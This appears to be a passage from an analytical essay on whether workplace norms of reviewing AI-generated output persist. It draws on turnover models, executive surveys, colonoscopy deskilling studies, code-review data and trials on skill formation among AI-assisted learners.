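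Field evidence suggests why an organisation's name has so much influence. *High-Fidelity Social Learning* (2026) reports a study with a Chilean charity that hired 400 people to listen to recordings of its fundraisers talking to pedestrians and estimate how likely each fundraiser was to sign up donors. The workers then saw other people's average estimate and could revise their own. Some messages attributed the average to people from the worker's own university or college, some to people from a high-ranked or low-ranked institution, and others named no institution.

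Workers were 17 percentage points more likely to move towards an estimate from their own institution than towards one with no institution attached. Copying the other estimate exactly accounted for 13 of those points. Naming a prestigious institution had no significant effect. If employees respond to their employer as these workers did to their university, newcomers will copy colleagues more faithfully than they copy an admired outsider, so a firm's own managers would teach review better than a visiting expert. The university is only a stand-in for an employer, though, and revising one estimate is very different from acquiring a habit.

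Whom a newcomer meets first may also matter. In *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* (Zhou, Liu and Ho, 2015), participants played a game about trusting others with money, with one set of people after another. The first set influenced how cooperatively participants behaved more than the most recent set did. An employee's first manager, if careless, may therefore influence them more than a careful third manager does.

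All this evidence comes from brief tasks with strangers, in which nobody had a deadline or a client. Levine, Schilke and colleagues defend experiments in *Primer for Experimental Methods in Organization Theory* because the researcher can vary one feature and hold the rest constant, which is nearly impossible in a real company. They also note that no single study, whatever its method, can show that a finding holds elsewhere. They cite an estimate that only about half of the findings from archival data held up in other times and places, so the same limit applies to the studies of chief executives. The experiments are a reasonable guide to what makes a norm last longer or fade faster, but not to how many years it will last.

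### Harrison and Carroll's simulated firms

*Keeping the Faith* (Harrison and Carroll, 1991) uses computer simulation to follow a firm's culture over many years as employees join and leave. Each employee has a score for how fully he or she holds the values that management wants. The mix of scores in the firm changes with whom it hires, how managers and colleagues influence people once they join, and who leaves.

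A simplified version of the part about influence, which doesn't reproduce their notation, looks like this:

change in C = a · [M(1 − C) + P(A − C) − D·C]

C is one employee's score, from 0 to 1, and A is the average score of her colleagues. M is the strength of the managers' pull towards full commitment, P is the strength of the colleagues' pull towards their own average, and D is the rate at which commitment decays when nothing sustains it. The factor a measures how open she is to influence and falls with length of service.

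A recruit has a score of 0.4 in a firm where the average is 0.7, *M* and *P* are both 0.3, *D* is 0.1 and *a* is 1. Her managers add 0.18 to her score, her colleagues add 0.09, and decay removes 0.04, so she ends the period at 0.63. For someone with the same starting score and twenty years' service, *a* might be 0.1, and the same pressures would change the score by a tenth as much.

Setting the change to zero shows where such a firm ends up if nobody joins or leaves. Once everyone has the same score, A equals C, the colleagues' term disappears, and the score settles at

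C = M / (M + D)

With the numbers above, that is 0.75. Colleagues help a newcomer catch up, but in this version they don't affect the level at which the firm settles. If managers stop asking for the behaviour, M is 0 and the score drifts down to 0, however close the colleagues are to one another. This result assumes that commitment always decays towards zero. In an audit firm, a regulator would probably stop the decline well before it reached 0.

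In the model, some people leave for reasons unrelated to the culture, and those with low scores are more likely to leave because they don't fit in. In the simulations, cultures generally settled at a steady level even when turnover was high, and turnover often made them more stable.

A simple example shows how this result can arise. If eight people in a team of ten score 0.8 and two score 0.3, the average is 0.7. If the two low scorers leave and the firm replaces them with recruits who score 0.5, the average rises to 0.74 before anyone has taught the recruits anything. The recruits are also more open to teaching than the people they replaced.

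The same mechanism can work against review. The model's score measures agreement with what management wants, and a company that has bought AI software to save time may want reports sent out quickly. Employees who insist on reading everything would fit worst there. If they leave, the firm loses its careful reviewers faster than it would through retirement alone, and recruits quickly learn to work without them.

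*The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, a later simulation study by Carroll and Harrison, drops the idea that colleagues pull towards a single average. Every member influences every other to some degree, and the strength of each tie changes with how similar the two people are. Careful reviewers in such a firm would probably listen mostly to each other. A survey could then find that the firm checks half its documents when one department checks nearly all of them and another hardly any.

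### A smaller model, with assumed numbers

Harrison and Carroll's model is too complex to work by hand. The simpler model below is enough to compare how a firm loses a norm of review when its managers leave and when they stay but grow lax. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions.

Let m be the average strength of the norm among a firm's managers, measured as the share of AI-drafted reports they read properly before the reports go out. Each year the firm replaces a share r of its managers. New managers arrive with a strength of e and close a share s of the gap between themselves and the incumbents in their first year. Managers who stay lose a share d of their habit each year. Then

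m(next) = (1 − r)(1 − d)m + r[e + s(m − e)]

Suppose managers now read 80% of reports, new managers would read 30% if nobody taught them, and the firm replaces a tenth of its managers each year. With s = 0.8 and no decay, the new managers reach 70% in their first year. The firm's average in the following year is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79%.

To find out where this leads, collect the terms in m. Each year, the distance between m and its long-run level shrinks by the factor

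λ = (1 − r)(1 − d) + rs

so the time it takes to cover half that distance is ln 2 / (−ln λ) years. The long-run level is r(1 − s)e / (1 − λ).

| Share of the gap new managers close (s) | Yearly decay among incumbents (d) | Years to cover half the distance | Reports read after 10 years | After 20 years | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 34 | 71% | 63% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 52% | 39% | 30% |
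| 0.8 | 5% | 10 | 45% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 5 | 35% | 23% | 19% |

Without decay, good teaching greatly slows the loss of the norm. The firm that closes 80% of the gap still has managers reading 63% of reports after twenty years, when it has replaced most of its original managers. But it is heading for the same 30% as the firm that barely teaches, because each group of new managers falls slightly short of the last. This is a slower version of Jacobs and Campbell's result. The norm holds indefinitely only if s is 1 and d is 0.

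Decay of 5% a year has a larger effect than its size suggests. In the first year, at the firm that teaches well, replacing a tenth of the managers lowers the average by 1 percentage point, while decay lowers it by 3.6 points because it affects the nine in ten who stay. With turnover doubled to 20% a year and no decay, the average would still take 17 years to cover half the distance, compared with 10 years when turnover is 10% and decay is 5%. At the firm that teaches badly, the two losses are about equal, at 4 points from turnover and 3.6 from decay.

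Even perfect teaching can't preserve a norm if the incumbents who teach it follow it less closely over time. With s = 1 and d = 0.05, every new manager matches the incumbents within a year, but the norm still loses half its strength in about 15 years and eventually disappears.

With decay, the firm that teaches well has the lower long-run level, at 9% compared with 19%, because new managers copy what the incumbents do now. After about 18 years, that firm's incumbents read fewer reports than a newcomer would read unprompted, and from then on the teaching leads newcomers to read fewer reports.

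Nobody has measured d for review. It would be nearer 12% than 5% if managers resembled the American doctors whose training habits faded after residency, though those doctors' surroundings had often changed too. A firm that wants to know how long its standards will last therefore needs to check whether its current managers still read as much as they did three years ago. The retirement dates of its older staff are much easier to find but may be less useful.

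### What the small model leaves out

The model treats e as fixed, but companies choose whom they promote. If half the candidates for management would read 50% of reports and the other half 10%, the average is 30%. A firm that promotes only the careful half raises e to 50%, and with no decay its norm ends at 50%. If it promotes for speed and picks the other half, the norm ends at 10%. A promotion rule can therefore change the final level a lot even if the firm does no teaching. The model also assumes a steady supply of new managers, but firms that hire fewer beginners may later have fewer candidates to choose from.

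The model also leaves out outside rules. If an audit regulator penalises partners whose teams skip the review, the amount of review can't fall as low as the model predicts, though the penalty would hide any weakening in managers' own inclination toward review.

Averages also hide differences in influence. One head of department who sends work back unread may affect more recruits than ten colleagues who read their files unseen, since newcomers can copy only what they see. Jacobs and Campbell's participants called out their answers to the whole room, whereas much of a manager's checking is done alone and leaves no trace when she finds nothing wrong.

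Finally, the norm changes gradually in the model, but a serious mistake can strengthen it very quickly, as happened in the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island.

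## Whether managers trained before AI keep reviewing

In the small model of a firm, a norm of review depended heavily on how quickly managers lose the habit while they stay in their posts. AI has changed the work of many people who learned their jobs long before it arrived, and a few studies have recorded what they did next. If imprints held firmly, today's senior managers should be the most careful checkers of AI output, because nearly all of them held their first jobs before 2023.

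Managers who trained before generative AI mostly supervise staff who did too. A clerk of 35 and a director of 60 both trained before it, so a survey that compares ranks mostly compares one group of pre-AI workers with another. Researchers would learn more by asking whether people with the older training still check AI output and, if they check less, what they have lost. A manager who lets a wrong figure through may lack the skill to see it, the disposition to look for it, or the time. Each of these problems has a different remedy, which helps in telling them apart.

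| What the manager lacks | How the wrong figure gets through | What would bring the checking back |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | She reads the page and sees nothing wrong | Practice, probably over months or years |
| Disposition | She could spot it but barely looks | A reason to look, such as a penalty or having to work without the software |
| Time | She would look, but forty reports are due by five o'clock | Fewer reports or more reviewers |

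### Executives' accounts of their own checking

*Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,002 full-time American desk workers who use AI in their jobs, conducted by Charter, a firm that researches working life. About a third of managers and executives trusted AI more than their own judgement on work decisions, compared with 16.3% of non-managers. Executives were more than twice as likely as workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague.

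The executives also reported more checking, with 81% saying they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, against 71% of workers. Yet they were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Executives have more authority than anyone to reject work, but checking a figure doesn't prevent an error if they doubt it and send it to the board anyway.

People who check more will have more doubts, which could explain part of the gap. But if doubts arose only from checking, and in proportion to it, executives would have about 1.14 times as many as workers (81 divided by 71), far below 3.3. The 3.3 ratio is also hard to interpret because Batchelder doesn't give the underlying percentages. They could be 2% of workers and 6.6% of executives, which would be a minor lapse, or 20% and 66%.

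Brian Elliott, who co-led the research for Charter, attributes the 3.3 figure to job security, since executives are less afraid that a mistake will cost them their job. He also thinks that leaders feel pressure to move fast and have all the answers, and that AI is good at the summaries they need but weaker on the specifics workers deal with. These are informed opinions that the survey figures don't test. Selection would also fit the figure, since companies often promote people who decide quickly and sound sure of themselves, and such people may have been using doubtful material before AI existed.

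The figures are also self-reported. An executive may count it as fact-checking when an assistant looks something up, and few people like to admit that they pass on AI output unread. Admissions of using output one doubts are probably more trustworthy than claims to check it. Trusting AI over one's own judgement can be wise, though, for example when a marketing director has a question about Danish payroll tax.

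Other surveys point both ways. *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 84% of executives were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, although 26% said that internal audits had caught AI mistakes before they reached the board or the public. Workiva sells reporting software, so it has an interest in the subject. *Managers are fixing AI's mistakes more than anyone else, new survey finds* (Miami Herald, 2026) covers a survey of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57% of managers, and 63% of vice-presidents and top executives, had fixed or redone work from colleagues who relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of staff who manage nobody. Managers receive more of other people's work, so they would receive more bad reports even if they were no more careful, but they still have to notice that a report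 is bad before they can redo it.

Elliott says the Charter survey found sharper divides by career stage than by age, which doesn't fit the idea that older training leaves people wary. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026), a smaller survey, doesn't fit it either. It found that 48% of Gen Z respondents distrusted AI's accuracy, compared with 29% of Gen X, though a single survey can't separate age from cohort. If the Charter answers are roughly honest, executives still have enough skill to notice doubtful output, but many are unwilling to act on their doubts.

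### Experienced doctors three months after AI arrived

Endoscopists in Poland provide a stricter test because researchers measured what the doctors found instead of asking how careful they were. These doctors perform colonoscopies, examining the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

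Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the software, and compared unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

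The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the software arrived (226 of 795) and in 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). Given the sample sizes, the fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. About a fifth of the patients in whom these doctors would once have found an adenoma may therefore have left without one being found.

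With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their rate before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit, because doctors working without it in those trials might already have been relying on it on other days. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers this claim hard to support without checking how each trial assigned its doctors.

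#### Skill, attention or a rush of patients

The researchers call the change "deskilling", but by their own reasoning it looks more like a loss of disposition than of skill. To show that the passage of time couldn't explain the result, they say that such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in skill over a short period. If so, a few months of using AI shouldn't have removed the ability to recognise an adenoma either. They explain the fall by saying that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it.

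Two earlier experiments cited in the Polish study fit this reading. Endoscopists moved their eyes less while the software was on, and doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected help from a computer. The speed of the fall in detection also fits. If a habit takes about five years to lose half its strength, as American doctors' spending habits may have done, it would lose only about 3% in three months. The Polish doctors' detection fell by about 21%, so if AI was the cause, it did more than let an old habit slowly fade.

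Time pressure could also explain the drop in detection. The centres performed 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced and 1,382 in the three months after, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients off their waiting lists. If each doctor hurried a little, detection would fall with or without AI. Testing this would require data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out, but the study had no record of it. Zhou counts this among the study's important gaps.

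The patients may have changed as well. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But the later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients over 60. The researchers adjusted for age only by dividing patients at 60, so age differences within those two groups could still have affected the rate. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they started highest, as tends to happen when ordinary months follow a few unusually good ones.

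Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned that AI alone may not have caused the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and treats it as an early signal.

#### What happened when the software was removed

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 is the closest to a follow-up, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. Six counted as experienced because they had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The trial recorded how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp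 (a growth of any kind) 5 millimetres or larger.

| Period | Experienced doctors | Less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With the software | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| After its removal | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' later detection rate was no longer distinguishable from their starting rate. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout. Three of the six found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, and three found more.

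This is reassuring about skill, because the trial was large enough that a fall as big as the Polish one is unlikely among experienced doctors, though it could have missed a smaller one. It is less reassuring about disposition, because the doctors in Norway had given up the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once the software has gone. If so, doctors who relied on the software start to look carefully again when they work without it. An office manager rarely gets that chance, since her company will probably keep its AI software running every day.

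The software didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, and the researchers suggest that some of them may have disliked it and paid it little attention. If so, the results may have stayed steady because those doctors never came to depend on it. The two studies also used different software and counted different things.

The doctors in these studies searched for growths themselves while software also looked for them, so neither study is quite about review. A manager reading an AI-written report is checking something a machine has already made. The experiments on breast X-rays come closer to that situation.

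### Whether experience helps people catch a machine's mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

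Years of practice therefore did protect radiologists, but the most experienced still did far worse with bad advice than with good advice. The group was also very small, and the invented suggestions and the habits of 2023 have little in common with daily use of current systems. The experiment does help separate skill from disposition, because the senior radiologists presumably knew how to rate the images but often accepted wrong suggestions anyway. This is automation bias in people who had learned the work without AI.

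Experience seems to give a similar advantage in software development. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, cite research suggesting that the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap between them and less experienced developers. Their own study, though, examines what happens to capable reviewers when work arrives faster than they can read it.

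### Twice the work for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company emailed its developers, telling them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and merging it adds the change. The study used company records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

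Monthly pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. Over the study, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that received automated review, in which an AI program comments on the code, rose from about 19% to about 84%.

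The changes look less like reviewers growing careless when worked out per person. The table applies the reported changes to a hypothetical 100 pull requests and ten reviewers, assuming the changes all have the same starting point.

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
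| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 15 |
| Commented reviews for each reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Silent approvals for each reviewer | 5.0 | 9.7 |

Each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before. The company's monthly figures show the same pattern, with the typical reviewer's commented reviews staying at about three a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. People kept reviewing carefully but lacked the time to do more of it, so careful review covered a much smaller share of the code. Approvals without comment and AI programs covered most of the rest.

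As far as the records show, reviewers were not more lenient with changes the company labelled as AI-written, as would be expected if they were no longer inclined to check a machine's work. Among changes by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. After the mandate, they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

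Lack of time may not fully explain this pattern. Some silent approvals may be real reviews, since someone can read a change closely and have no comments. Reviewers may also read less closely when they know an AI program has already gone through the code, and these records can't show that loss of disposition. Not every reviewer responded to the surge in changes by letting work through, since reviews with comments slowed down and never returned to their earlier speed. Late in the study, the company began to let AI approve some changes, which took those decisions away from reviewers.

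The company could reasonably ask whether any of this did harm, since its merge rate and the share of changes that developers later had to undo (reverts) both stayed roughly level. But the merge rate is a poor sign of quality when the people or programs deciding what to merge have become more lenient. The share of reverts is a little better, but it misses security holes, outages, and code that will be hard to maintain. He, Agarwal and colleagues claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also regard the company as close to an ideal place to introduce AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

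If the company resembles others, these changes happened mostly among people who had learned to review code before AI. Someone reviewing there in January 2024 had very likely worked in software before ChatGPT existed. The 246 developers who were active throughout produced 2.3 times as much as before, so newcomers don't explain the rise in work. Output rose by similar amounts at most levels of seniority after people adopted AI. Managers were the exception, with an increase of about 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code start writing it again. Writing code takes time that managers could spend reviewing, but the study didn't measure whether they reviewed less as a result.

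#### Evidence from other software projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, both before and after coding agents arrived. For changes made with AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very productive people must account for most of it.

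The organisations' "fleet operators", apparently developers who each run many AI agents at once, had the lowest review rates. By the end of the study period, colleagues reviewed less than 30% of their changes, or about 40% when the researchers followed the same active projects throughout. But colleagues reviewed only about 50% of these developers' changes in early 2024, before the tools existed. This looks like a selection effect, in which the developers who went on to run many agents were those whose work colleagues already checked least.

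Evidence from open-source projects, where volunteers and companies share code publicly, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than even core members did. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five AI agents studied drew more comments on average than human changes, although they were merged faster. The agents may have handled smaller, better-defined tasks, which take less time to judge. If so, the faster merges are weak evidence of careless review.

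### Pressure and accountability

People lost different things in the survey, the colonoscopies and the software company, but in each case working conditions offer a more direct explanation than the date of a first job. A paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, led by Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath, argues that time pressure and accountability matter most. Managers under time pressure are tempted to take a quick answer from AI instead of talking to colleagues or to the people a problem affects, and they gradually lose practical judgement, which the paper calls "epistemic deskilling". Managers who know they will have to answer for a decision think it through instead. Human Resources Director's *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?* (2026) describes the argument and adds a consultant's warning that pressure and accountability vary independently, and that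 the dangerous combination is a lot of pressure and little accountability.

This is only a theory, but it fits Elliott's picture of executives, who must have answers quickly and have little fear of losing their jobs. It also fits the software company, which counted merged changes but set no target for how well people read them. Under Cao's rule for when an inspection is worthwhile, doubling the workload made each inspection harder to justify, because every hour spent reading delayed more work while the penalty for missing an error apparently stayed the same.

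The theory also allows for a slower loss of skill. A manager who asks a chatbot why a project is late, instead of asking the people working on it, saves an afternoon but learns less about how projects go wrong. After ten years of this, she may lose some of the kind of skill that still separated senior radiologists from junior ones in 2023. The studies here followed people for two or three years at most, which is too short to detect such a loss.

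## Whether people who start their careers with AI learn to review

The senior radiologists who resisted more of a machine's wrong suggestions had learned to read X-rays without a machine's help. People who started their first job in 2024 may never get that practice, yet they will be reviewing work long after today's managers have retired. The last step in the argument, replacement, depends on whether they pick up the skill and the expectation of checking in some other way.

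### What routine work used to teach

A trainee auditor who tests invoices might count a sale in December when the delivery note says January. Her manager sends the file back, she finds the date, and from then on she checks dates. After a few hundred invoices, she knows what an ordinary one looks like and notices odd ones. The firm gave her the work because she was the cheapest person available, not because it planned to teach her. An opinion column at NDTV Profit describes an apprenticeship "hidden inside ordinary work".

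The worry is that trainees don't learn to review when AI does the work they would have learned from. If software tests the invoices and a trainee passes on the results, she makes fewer mistakes of her own, so her manager returns fewer files, and she can ask the software to fix any that do come back. Ten years later, when she is a manager reviewing AI-tested invoices, she may not see what's wrong with them because she has met few errors, and she may not think to look because her first manager rarely returned her work.

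This argument could be wrong in several ways. Routine work may have taught people less than those who stayed in the job believe, since those who learned nothing from it probably left. A trainee who reads AI output all day might also see many errors, perhaps more than she would have made herself. But she learns from them only if she notices them or someone points them out.

### Surgical trainees and the robot

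Surgery lost part of its apprenticeship before generative AI existed. *Shadow Learning* (2018) is a study by Matthew Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, of how surgical residents learned traditional open surgery and robotic surgery. He spent two years at five hospitals and watched 94 operations, totaling 478 hours, as he recalls in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). He then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 other leading teaching hospitals.

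In open surgery the senior surgeon needs help from a resident, who holds back tissue, later does some of the stitching, and takes on more of the operation over the years. Beane found that this approved way of learning worked well. In robotic surgery the surgeon controls the instruments herself from a console, which leaves the resident with little to do but watch. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents got "ten to twenty times less practice".

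Only a minority found a way round this, according to Beane's summary in The Conversation, *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*. They specialised in robotic work unusually early, rehearsed away from the operating theatre, and struggled through procedures with little supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning because it broke the profession's norms and happened out of sight, though senior staff tolerated it for its results.

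Surgical trainees learned by helping the surgeon, and they lost that training when she no longer needed help, although no hospital had decided to end it. A manager who can get a first draft from software has the same reason to stop asking a trainee for one.

The comparison is limited because the surgeon at the console still did the operation and was there to explain each step, whereas a trainee with a chatbot may have no expert nearby. Two years of observation also can't show whether the other residents caught up once they had patients of their own.

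### Programmers learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI gets in the way of learning. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and were told to finish as fast as they could.

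Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant that would write the complete answer if asked. The other half had documentation and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code, and finding errors. They left out questions on writing code because programmers can easily look up the small details. The quiz covered roughly what a reviewer needs to know.

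People with the AI assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz and people without it about 65%, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about once in a hundred trials. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, according to Engineer's Codex. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them alone, which is how the trainee auditor learned to look at dates.

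They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began alone, then handed over more and more | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked it only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
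| Asked for code together with explanations | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code until they understood it | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who had no assistant. But the 26 people were split across six patterns, with about four in each. They also chose their own way of working, so those curious enough to ask why the code works would probably have done better anyway.

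More than half the participants had been programming for seven years or longer, so the trial tested experienced people learning something new rather than beginners. It lasted one sitting and didn't reward them for understanding the library. A new employee who will use the library every day for a year has more reason and more time to learn it.

Other trials have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The review also covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

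Differences in how people used AI may explain much of the apparent contradiction between these results. In the 1,222-person trials, the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In the Contractor and Reyes trial, the gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once it was gone. Participants again chose how to use the assistant, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the explanation is right, time pressure on newcomers matters a lot, because someone with a deadline in an hour is likely to ask for the solution.

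### Asking Claude before a colleague

A trainee used to ask the person at the next desk, who might answer and then add that the partner always asks to see the delivery note. That taught her both how to do the test and what the office expected. Software can explain the test, but usually not what the partner expects.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, and interviewed 53 of them. Claude had become the first place employees took questions they once asked colleagues. One employee said 80 to 90% of their questions went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees said they worked with their teams much as before.

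Several saw a problem that Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose, or never build, if they leave the coding to Claude. One senior engineer mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing the work the hard way. A security engineer described a clever but dangerous proposal from Claude, the kind a talented junior might make, and said only someone with experience would recognise the problem.

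The respondents were Anthropic employees describing their own company's product in a survey that wasn't anonymous. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who agreed, and they may well have had stronger views than the rest. It also acknowledges the findings probably don't generalise to other organisations yet.

The Brazilian interviews in *Verification-Conditioned Use* show the same change from the junior side. In 12 of 13 cases, questions to senior colleagues had shifted from how to write something to company rules and system design. One developer used to ask how to implement a feature and now asks whether his implementation follows the company's rules.

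In a sense this is an improvement, because the junior is now asking for a review. But senior colleagues learn what a junior doesn't understand from the junior's basic questions. Pedro Henrique Andriotti Bastos and Danilo Ribeiro, who ran the study, suggest that mentors may now have to ask about the basics themselves.

### Fewer first jobs

People can't learn to review on the job if they aren't hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the gap for young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported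 it in August 2025.

The 19% is a gap relative to less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Suppose both groups started with 100 young workers and the less exposed group grew to 110. The exposed group would then have about 89, which is 19% below 110, so it would have lost about 11% of its young workers.

Critics disputed the cause as soon as the first version came out, Fortune (2026) reports, although the researchers had tried to account for other economic shocks. The obvious alternative explanation is an ordinary slump in hiring, since technology companies were already laying people off before they had much use for AI. The timing gives the critics some support. A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022 onwards, but ChatGPT came out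 only that November, and very few employers can have reorganised their hiring around it within weeks.

The SIEPR brief shows that employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. An industry slump should have hurt them too, though perhaps less, because companies usually stop hiring before they start firing. The gap was also still widening in 2026, which fits the spread of AI better than a single shock several years earlier. AI and a slump probably both played a part, but nobody has convincingly said how much each contributed.

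Whatever the cause, employers with fewer entry-level jobs to fill can be choosier, as in a downturn, so the beginners of 2025 may be more able than those of 2019. They might then review as well as their predecessors did even if starting with AI had taught them less, and a simple comparison of cohorts would miss that loss in learning.

### Juniors with a rule of their own

The thirteen Brazilian interns and junior developers were cautious about trusting AI. Whether they used it depended mostly on whether they could check the result, and less on deadlines or difficulty. One of them said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". Beginners with little knowledge therefore avoided AI on unfamiliar tasks, where one might expect them to rely on it most. The only person who didn't use it at work at all had been there for four months.

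Another broke the rule by letting AI write a business rule he didn't understand into a financial project. The client noticed the error, and the team had to reverse the operations. His case counts against one part of the worry, that AI removes the mistakes people learn from, since here it produced a bigger one.

People who use AI only for what they can already judge also fall behind colleagues who ignore the rule, because they have to learn everything else more slowly, without AI. Bastos and Ribeiro call this the formative paradox. Employers now want beginners who can judge code, but the quickest way to produce code gives beginners less practice at judging it. Three of the thirteen said their deadlines already assumed the use of AI, and only one worked for a company with structured training in it.

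There's reason to discount what the participants said about themselves. Nearly all thought AI makes people dependent, yet nearly all denied that it had happened to them. The researchers had also found many of them through personal contacts.

Colleagues may also hold newcomers to a standard for the work they hand over, even in offices where AI is widely used. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. From the answers they drew up an "AI work etiquette", a list of what co-workers expect of one another when they prepare, share and take responsibility for work done with AI.

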